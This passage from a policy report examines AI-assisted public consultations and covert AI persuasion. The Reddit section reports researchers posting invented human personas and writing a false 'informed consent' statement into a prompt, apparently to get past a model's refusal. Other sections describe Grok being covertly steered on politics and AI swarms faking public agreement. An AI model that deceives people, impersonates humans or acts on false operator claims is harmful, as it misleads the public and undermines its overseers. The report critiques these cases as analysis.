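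On average, participants answered about half a question more correctly after the discussion than before. Their support for most of the proposals fell slightly but stayed above 80%. The biggest change was in support for requiring platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, which dropped from 83% to 56%. The ministry's summary leaves out this drop and highlights a 2.6-point rise in support for detecting AI-generated content.

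The summary also highlights that 85% wanted platforms to take primary responsibility for the problem. But 86% wanted the government to take primary responsibility, so at least 71% agreed with both statements. Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024), an entry in a public database of such events, gives only the first figure, as support for self-regulation. A reader would reasonably conclude that people preferred self-regulation to government regulation, which the survey doesn't show.

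The ministry describes no control group or follow-up survey, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the discussion or how long the change lasted.

Less than four weeks later, the ministry discussed the results with international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to a government testing centre. The ministry also linked the results to a draft anti-fraud law that would make advertisers disclose deepfakes. But the cabinet had recently proposed this law, and the ministry doesn't identify any clause the assembly changed.

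### Washington's Socratic chatbot

In 2025 Washington, DC, used the platform deliberation.io to have an AI question residents about their views. In experiments on the platform, Socratic questions had moderated extreme opinions. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), the first discussions, in March, were about AI in education. In July the platform was part of a public meeting on the city government's use of AI.

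On this platform, people consider a topic alone, discuss it with the AI and see how other users' opinions are distributed. The AI then writes follow-up questions to keep the discussion going. Pei, Enríquez and colleagues built the platform and made its code public. They intend the AI to support human judgement without replacing it.

The city's technology office said the main conclusion of the July meeting was that citizens want AI to make it easier to deal with the government. But people who choose to attend a meeting about AI probably like it more than most residents do. The Stanford Daily does not report how many people took part or any policy that resulted, so it is hard to judge whether the consultation was useful.

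### A million votes in Bowling Green

In February and March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, asked people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could post ideas and vote on other people's through Polis, an open-source program. A Google tool called Sensemaker then grouped the ideas by theme and measured how much agreement each received, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes, which Sensemaker turned into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics.

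Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting draws 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. The county reached far more people this time, with help from over 100 community partners, according to the National Civic League's *2026 All-America City Finalist* (2026). PBS puts participation at about 10% of the residents of Bowling Green, the county's main city. But the website was open to the whole county and to visitors, so the share of eligible people who took part was lower. Participants also chose to join, so their votes can't show what everyone else thinks.

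The 8,000 participants cast a million votes, an average of about 125 each. Voting that often leaves little time to think about each idea, and people could vote without hearing the case against their choice. The exercise was therefore closer to a large opinion survey than to deliberation, and it had no control group to show whether participants learned anything.

Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that the tool saved 28 days of work, and that 83% of local residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. Both figures come from Google, which made the tool. Planners still had to interpret the results before using them in the county's formal planning documents. With 4,000 ideas to choose from, officials could probably find public support for many projects they already favoured.

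### Engaged California

California's state government has consulted the public three times through its Engaged California programme. The first consultation was for people affected by the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. According to Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans*, volunteers submitted 1,289 comments, which experts turned into 19 policy options with the help of AI. Participants then discussed the options online and cast 3,977 votes on them. Each option received an average of 209 votes, far fewer than the "more than 3,000" people the programme says it invited.

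California officials published a response to each of the five most popular options, as the Irish parliament required its government to do. But some of the actions they listed came before the vote. The most popular option was to bury power lines. For this, the state lists an order to speed up the work, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2025, the same month residents began submitting comments.

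Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, praises the civil tone of the discussion and the links between recommendations and individual comments. Weinberg belongs to Carnegie California, a research group that works with the programme, but also reports that participants were not fully representative, that the state could not easily pay them, and that brief written exchanges are generally not enough to settle difficult trade-offs. Weinberg recommends independent evaluation. The programme's own accounts of its first two consultations do not describe a control group or a later survey of participants.

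The second consultation asked the state's 247,000 employees how to make government more efficient. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom reports in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) that about 1,450 of them (0.6%) contributed 2,500 ideas, and takes this as a sign that people make an effort when they feel heard. A simpler explanation is that the employees who volunteered already had something to say.

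The third consultation, on AI, opened to every Californian in May 2026. Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants, fewer than one in 10,000 residents. According to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, officials could see which regions and industries were missing from the responses, and released the raw data for others to analyse. They also planned live discussions among a smaller group chosen to represent the state's workforce.

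The results came out in October. Three themes had the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the recommendations "will help guide policy decisions". That wording commits the governor to very little, and the themes are broad enough to fit many different laws.

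The best information on cost comes from a legislative analysis of the California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), a bill to make Engaged California permanent. The office that runs the programme said it could do this within its existing budget, but other agencies that had to help might together spend more than $150,000 a year. The bill would also require the office to report who took part in each consultation and what happened to the previous year's recommendations. This would make it harder to present decisions made before a consultation as responses to it.

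### How sorting can distort minority views

The state employees' consultation is the best documented example of AI making mistakes with public comments. In *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, the California Office of Data and Innovation explains that it first wanted to rank the most popular solutions. A language model extracted the problems and solutions from each comment, but the comments were too long and varied for staff to match and count. The office sorted the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead.

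Researchers categorised a random sample of comments by hand, and a model applied the categories to the rest. Most comments got four subthemes or fewer, but the model sometimes applied all 65 to a comment it couldn't classify.

Mislabelled comments distort rare concerns the most. Suppose a model wrongly added 20 comments to every subtheme. A subtheme that 500 comments had raised would grow only to 520, but one that ten had raised would grow to 30, and two thirds of its comments would be irrelevant. An official who read those 30 for evidence of a problem might decide that the problem wasn't serious.

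The office's engineers found the error by checking for labels the model had used too often. They made the instructions more specific and labelled the last difficult cases by hand. They also kept a record of every prompt and model version so others could audit the work. The office does not report how often the model's labels matched the researchers' own, so the remaining error rate is unknown.

Rare views can also be lost before the model starts labelling. If researchers draw up their categories after reading 100 random comments, a concern raised in 1% of all comments has a 37% chance of being missed (0.99¹⁰⁰). The model would then have no label for it. Reading a larger sample helps, as does letting the model suggest new categories.

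In the fire consultation, staff used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to look for themes. According to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*, they worded their questions to the model in different ways and focused on the answers that came up often. This should filter out themes the model had invented, but it could also filter out real concerns that only a few people had raised.

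Sorting by subject can hide disagreement too. Some fire survivors wanted more apartments in their neighbourhoods, while others thought more housing would be dangerous in a fire zone. A count of comments about housing density would not show officials that the two groups wanted opposite things. Engaged California dealt with this by quoting both groups. Bowling Green had a more systematic safeguard. Residents had voted on the individual ideas, so anyone who doubted the summary could compare it with the votes.

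These problems have to be weighed against what happens without AI. California's environmental agency has a backlog of public comments that nobody has examined, and its staff are developing tools to deal with it. Summarizing comments imperfectly is better than leaving them unread, as long as officials can still find the originals.

### Twenty thousand emails about gas appliances

Checking the summary does not help if the comments are fake. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that the regulator received more than 20,000 comments against the rules and that its board rejected them 7 to 5. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, later found that the comments had come from CiviClick, which sells an AI-powered platform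 for political campaigns.

It is unclear how many of the senders were real supporters. Someone who agrees to send an AI-drafted email is still expressing an opinion, much like someone who signs a form letter, but sending an email in another person's name without asking is forgery. When the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written or known about the message, according to *Advocates call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* by California Environmental Voters, a campaign group that supported the rules. The emails may have swayed the board, but its members could also have had other reasons for voting no.

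An attack on this scale would overwhelm a consultation like the one on the Los Angeles fires. If 20,000 campaign messages had arrived alongside the 1,289 comments, they would have made up 94% of the total. A model summarizing the main themes would have reported the campaign's message as the public's biggest concern, even if it had sorted every comment correctly. Removing duplicates might not solve the problem, because AI can word each message differently.

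*California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) discusses SB 1159, a bill introduced in response, which would specify that AI systems are not "members of the public" under California's open meetings and public records laws. Weinberg supports the principle but points out that officials would still have to work out which comments came from people. The definition also wouldn't by itself stop a campaign like the one in Los Angeles, where the emails appeared to come from named individuals.

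Contacting a random sample of senders takes little work and can reveal forgery. If 5% of the comments were forged, a check of 60 senders would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forgery (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), provided that everyone replied honestly. Officials can also stop treating the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, since a good argument against the appliance rules deserves an answer however many people make it.

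Taiwan's recruitment method is harder to flood because the government chose the phone numbers at random, but it is not completely secure because so few people reply. Someone who controlled one in every 1,000 numbers could expect about 200 of the 200,000 invitations, and if they answered them all, they would supply about a tenth of the replies. But they would then have to find people to spend an afternoon in live discussions, which costs far more than generating emails.

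## Hidden AI persuasion and the safeguards against it

People can also use AI to invent participants in informal online discussions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich did this on r/changemyview, a Reddit discussion group with almost four million users. Users who replied didn't know they were arguing with a machine. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising South African politics in unrelated conversations. Its users knew they were talking to a chatbot, but not that someone had changed its instructions.

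### Invented people on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that persuade them. In their anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), researchers report using language models to reply to 1,061 posts, each randomly assigned to one of three methods. The first gave the models only the post. The second added the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, chose one in a knockout tournament judged by a language model, and usually waited about 15 minutes before posting it.

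Some replies described invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that posed as a survivor of statutory rape and another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. A third criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man". The researchers say they checked every comment for harm before posting it, which would mean a person approved these stories.

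The prompt for the profiling model stated that the users had "provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. That statement was false and was presumably meant to stop the model from refusing. A model can't check such a statement, so a safeguard that relies on the operator's statements won't stop a dishonest operator.

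The researchers said that no user ever suggested the comments came from AI. According to The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025), the experiment came to light because the researchers told the group's moderators about it afterwards and asked to inform the members. The moderators wanted the researchers to apologize and not publish. After more than a month of argument, the moderators told the members themselves in April 2025.

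According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university says the committee advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice isn't binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

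The researchers defended the deception by saying that real manipulators don't announce themselves, so a realistic test couldn't either. That is a fair point about the method, but it doesn't explain why they didn't involve the moderators, who had helped other researchers before. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the group's discussions. Such a test deceives nobody, though it can't show whether the people who wrote the posts would have changed their minds.

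Posters awarded deltas to 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of those based on the post alone, and 9% of those from the model trained on successful comments, compared with about 3% of human replies. The researchers didn't randomly assign whether a person or an AI replied, which weakens the comparison between the two. Each AI reply was also the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes hasty replies as well as careful ones. The analysis left out more than half of the posts because they were later deleted, and the people who kept theirs up may have been more willing to award deltas.

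The comparison among the AI methods is sounder. It agrees with the British and Polish experiments, in which knowing about the person added little.

### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. Grok then answered questions about unrelated topics, such as baseball and video games, with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had been making similar claims, which the South African government strongly denies.

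Grok posts many of its replies publicly on X, so people soon noticed the change. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got an answer about white farmers. Grok's answers were so alike that she concluded someone had written the topic into its instructions. SpaceDaily reports that Grok also told one user its creators had instructed it to raise the subject. Chatbots often misdescribe their own instructions, but nearly two days after the change, xAI confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

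A single employee was therefore able to change what a widely used chatbot told the public. The employee was caught because the instruction worked so badly. A subtler instruction might have lasted much longer, since users of the covert basic income assistant rated it only slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to monitor its answers around the clock. It had already blamed an employee in February, when Grok's instructions told it to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. The new rules could prevent a third case of this kind, but they don't limit what the company itself decides to do.

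### Faking public agreement

The Zurich accounts each argued with one author, but accounts that worked together could make a view look popular. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. They argue that people often base their opinions on what others seem to think, so a swarm could change opinions without making a good argument.

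Suppose 20 residents comment online on a plan to close the high street to cars, 12 against and 8 in favour. If someone adds 30 AI accounts that each post a comment supporting the plan, 38 of the 50 comments (76%) are in favour, and a newcomer will think most of the town supports it.

Many opinions are better evidence than one only if people formed them separately. When n people's errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, a standard formula gives the number of independent opinions their average is worth:

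n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Fifty opinions with a pairwise correlation of only 0.1 carry about as much information as 8 independent opinions. If all 50 repeat one source, they carry only as much as one. A swarm of AI accounts hides this correlation by varying the accounts' wording and personalities.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that a swarm has changed public opinion. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional. Their main example from before generative AI is Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which people ran the fake accounts. About 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI would make such a campaign cheaper and more convincing, but it would still have to reach people who didn't already agree.

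Parts of the threat already exist. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites documented networks of fake accounts that use language models. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can, without direct human control, reproduce the coordination seen in real campaigns. This evidence describes how the accounts behave but gives little indication of whether they persuade anyone.

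*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from simple automated accounts and from invented personalities that people direct. By that standard, the Zurich accounts were not a swarm, because people reviewed the posts. The 20,000 emails to the Los Angeles air regulator were not a swarm either, although they are the closest real case of AI exaggerating public agreement on a decision. In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate those emails, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

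Fake publics can also influence chatbots. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers. They infer that its main purpose is to get AI companies to collect its text as training data. If this works, a chatbot could repeat propaganda without anyone at the company instructing it to.

### Finding the accounts

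Older detection systems look for accounts that behave too much alike, for example by posting the same link within seconds. Language models can easily vary the wording and timing. *TeleTwin* cites a simulation in which detectors trained on traditional data became less accurate against accounts run by a language model.

Platforms have some chance of detecting hidden AI accounts because they can see information that users can't, such as where and how an account logs in. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports Reddit's claim that it had identified most of the Zurich accounts before anyone disclosed the experiment. Reddit has an interest in saying so, and the accounts still posted more than 1,700 comments.

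Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for suspicious coordination, open their systems to public audits, and let users hide posts that are probably from a swarm. But genuine protests also produce sudden bursts of similar messages. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of real people. It would flag 900 fakes and 1,980 real people, so deleting every flagged account would silence more than twice as many real people as fakes. Asking flagged users to prove they are real would do less harm, although it could discourage people who need to stay anonymous.

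### Laws that require disclosure

NPR reported in July 2026 that California and North Dakota require political campaigns to tell recipients in their first text if they are talking to a virtual assistant. New Jersey was then considering a disclosure rule for campaigns that use generative AI to provide election information.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. The EU's rules on political advertising go further by requiring an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it was targeted using personal data, to explain how. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that those rules don't govern AI chatbots.

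Josh Justice, who runs a rival texting company, told NPR that a disclaimer would defeat the purpose of using AI to text voters, but the evidence suggests that a disclaimer would hardly affect persuasion. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an AI label made almost no difference to persuasion (0.06 points out of 100, with a 90% interval of −2.0 to 2.1), although 98% of the people who saw it recalled it afterwards. Three in ten of those who saw no label falsely remembered one.

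Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes another study that found little evidence that AI messages persuade people because they come from AI. This finding fits Chen and colleagues' result on immigration.

Labels may still be useful where people would otherwise be deceived. With an honest label on the Reddit comments, readers would have known that the shelter worker didn't exist. People also have a right to know what they are talking to, even if knowing doesn't change their minds, and some might decline to talk to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't measure that because they required every participant to chat. The main weakness of labels is that they depend on the people who deploy the AI to apply them. The Reddit group already banned AI-generated comments, and the Zurich researchers knowingly broke the rule.

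### Warnings about one-sided chatbots

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people's views shifted only half as much when they had also read the chatbot's goal and instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a general warning that doesn't require the campaign to reveal anything. They told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side.

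In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party. The stronger version of this partisan message added a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

| What people read before the chat | Trial | Reduction in persuasion |
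|---|---|---|
| An AI label with the chatbot's goal and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | About half |
| AI can be prompted to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | 48% (37% to 60%) |
| ChatGPT is biased against your party, milder version | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, stronger version | DiGiuseppe and Robison | 28% (16% to 40%) |

An election office or a school could give the general warning cheaply and without anyone else's cooperation. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference. The warnings did not detectably reduce trust in AI overall.

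The 48% figure is less certain than its interval suggests. Orchinik and Rand turned the result for each topic into a percentage before averaging. When they averaged in points instead, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 2.1 points. People who got no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so that would be a cut of only about a quarter. Neither estimate is clearly better, because the two averages weight the experiments differently and the 8.4 is very imprecise (0.5 to 16.3).

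The protection could also be larger. The chatbot usually argued against the person's starting view, so some of the 8.4 points may be ordinary drift towards the middle, which a warning wouldn't prevent.

All three trials measured attitudes straight after one conversation. Someone who sees the same warning every day may stop reading it. Participants who had just read that a chatbot might manipulate them may also have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds.

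### Warnings that also block corrections

A warning that halves the effect of every conversation weakens true persuasion as much as false. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows how a warning can make truthful corrections less effective. Their chatbot was told to stay truthful while correcting economic misconceptions, such as the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves and that a government's budget works like a household's. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those given the stronger warning.

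The warned participants wrote and argued more, but this was not necessarily better deliberation. They were defending claims that most academic economists reject, and afterwards they were less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. A politician could use the same method to protect supporters from inconvenient facts, by telling them that the chatbot belongs to the other side.

Disclosing a chatbot's purpose may weaken corrections less than it weakens one-sided persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's debunking chatbot still worked on people who knew its aim, and people who know the purpose would plausibly discount a selective case more than a sound rebuttal. A separate study would have to compare the two effects.

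Even an honest campaign could face a backlash, though. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, people who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted the campaign penalized more heavily. That chatbot was instructed to conceal its goal, so people might react less negatively to a health agency with nothing to hide.

### Auditing the answers

In July 2025 users accused Grok of leaning to the right again. Fortune (2025) reported that its new instructions were to assume that some information from the media was biased. The New York Times then asked Grok 41 political questions from a survey organisation under the different instructions xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

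By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025)). xAI could influence the answers, but not precisely.

Asking a chatbot the same questions under different instructions is a good way to catch a change in its answers. It is less useful for deciding which answers are neutral, since people disagree about that. xAI's promise to publish its instructions is valuable partly because access to old versions makes this test possible. However, published instructions don't reveal changes made through training, and outsiders have to trust that the company uses them.

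Survey questions would also miss an assistant that slips politics into a conversation about something else. Auditors would have to hold ordinary conversations with the assistant to detect this. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, basic income came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. At that rate, an auditor would need 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.966⁸⁷). One mention would not show bias, because an unbiased assistant may also bring up basic income. The auditor would need many more conversations and an unaltered version of the assistant for comparison.

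Audits don't interfere with useful conversations, but someone has to act on the results. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that the US government would require companies selling it AI to measure political bias. Such a requirement gives companies a financial reason to check for bias but leaves the measurement to them. It also lets a government with its own political interests decide what counts as biased.

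### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have connected their chatbots to reliable voting information, and Anthropic publishes a test of political even-handedness. Measures like these help voters and block little of value. But they are voluntary, so a company can drop them when they become inconvenient.

xAI said Grok's instructions on South Africa violated its "internal policies and core values", so having a policy wasn't enough. Requiring two people to approve every change would stop a rogue employee, but not an owner who wanted the change. In that case, the remaining check is that users or auditors notice and object. Velez and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this, because they think a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

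### Slower chatbots and opposing ones

Regulators could limit how much a political chatbot writes and how quickly, since AI was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed. People would have more time to think about each claim. But the limit would also apply to someone who wants a full explanation of a ballot measure, and it wouldn't make the claims more accurate. Regulators would have to decide which conversations are political, and a campaign could get around a limit on each message by sending more messages. The limit also wouldn't stop fake accounts on Reddit, which already write short comments and wait before posting.

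One safeguard that would restrict nobody is to give people easy access to a chatbot that argues the other side. The evidence that this could work is indirect but encouraging. Opposing messages removed most of the effect of deep canvassing about jails, and a corrective conversation reversed the conspiracy beliefs that another chatbot had created. Someone who talked to chatbots on both sides might end up near where they started, but better informed about each side's arguments.

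Hearing the opposing case from a second chatbot is a safeguard only if both chatbots are accurate and equally capable. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the side with the most powerful AI could win even with a weaker case. People also have to want the second conversation, and only about one in 100 replied to a campaign's text. An AI company could reduce the effort by offering the opposing case within the same chat. This would be a mistake on factual questions, because the chatbot could end up arguing for a debunked theory to someone who already believes it.

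### Models that nobody can recall

Many of these measures depend on a company controlling the chatbot. But people can run open models on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor conversations or enforce a speed limit. The Zurich researchers used one of these, Llama 3.1, alongside commercial models, and the covert basic income assistant ran partly on another, DeepSeek V3.2. Banning new releases wouldn't remove the copies people already have, and it would take cheap tools away from researchers and town councils.

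Governments can instead regulate the people who use the models. California's disclosure rule applies to a campaign whichever model it uses, and a regulator can fine a campaign that has an address and a bank account. A foreign government that runs fake accounts is harder to punish, so enforcement falls mostly to the platforms where the accounts appear.

Platforms may be reluctant to adopt these safeguards, because fake accounts increase the activity figures that help them sell advertising. Schroeder and colleagues suggest making compliance a condition of access to app stores and advertising markets. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want to stop it.

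General warnings and opposing arguments would still be available against a foreign campaign because they don't require control of the model. But neither helps much unless people suspect persuasion, and nobody on r/changemyview seems to have suspected it.
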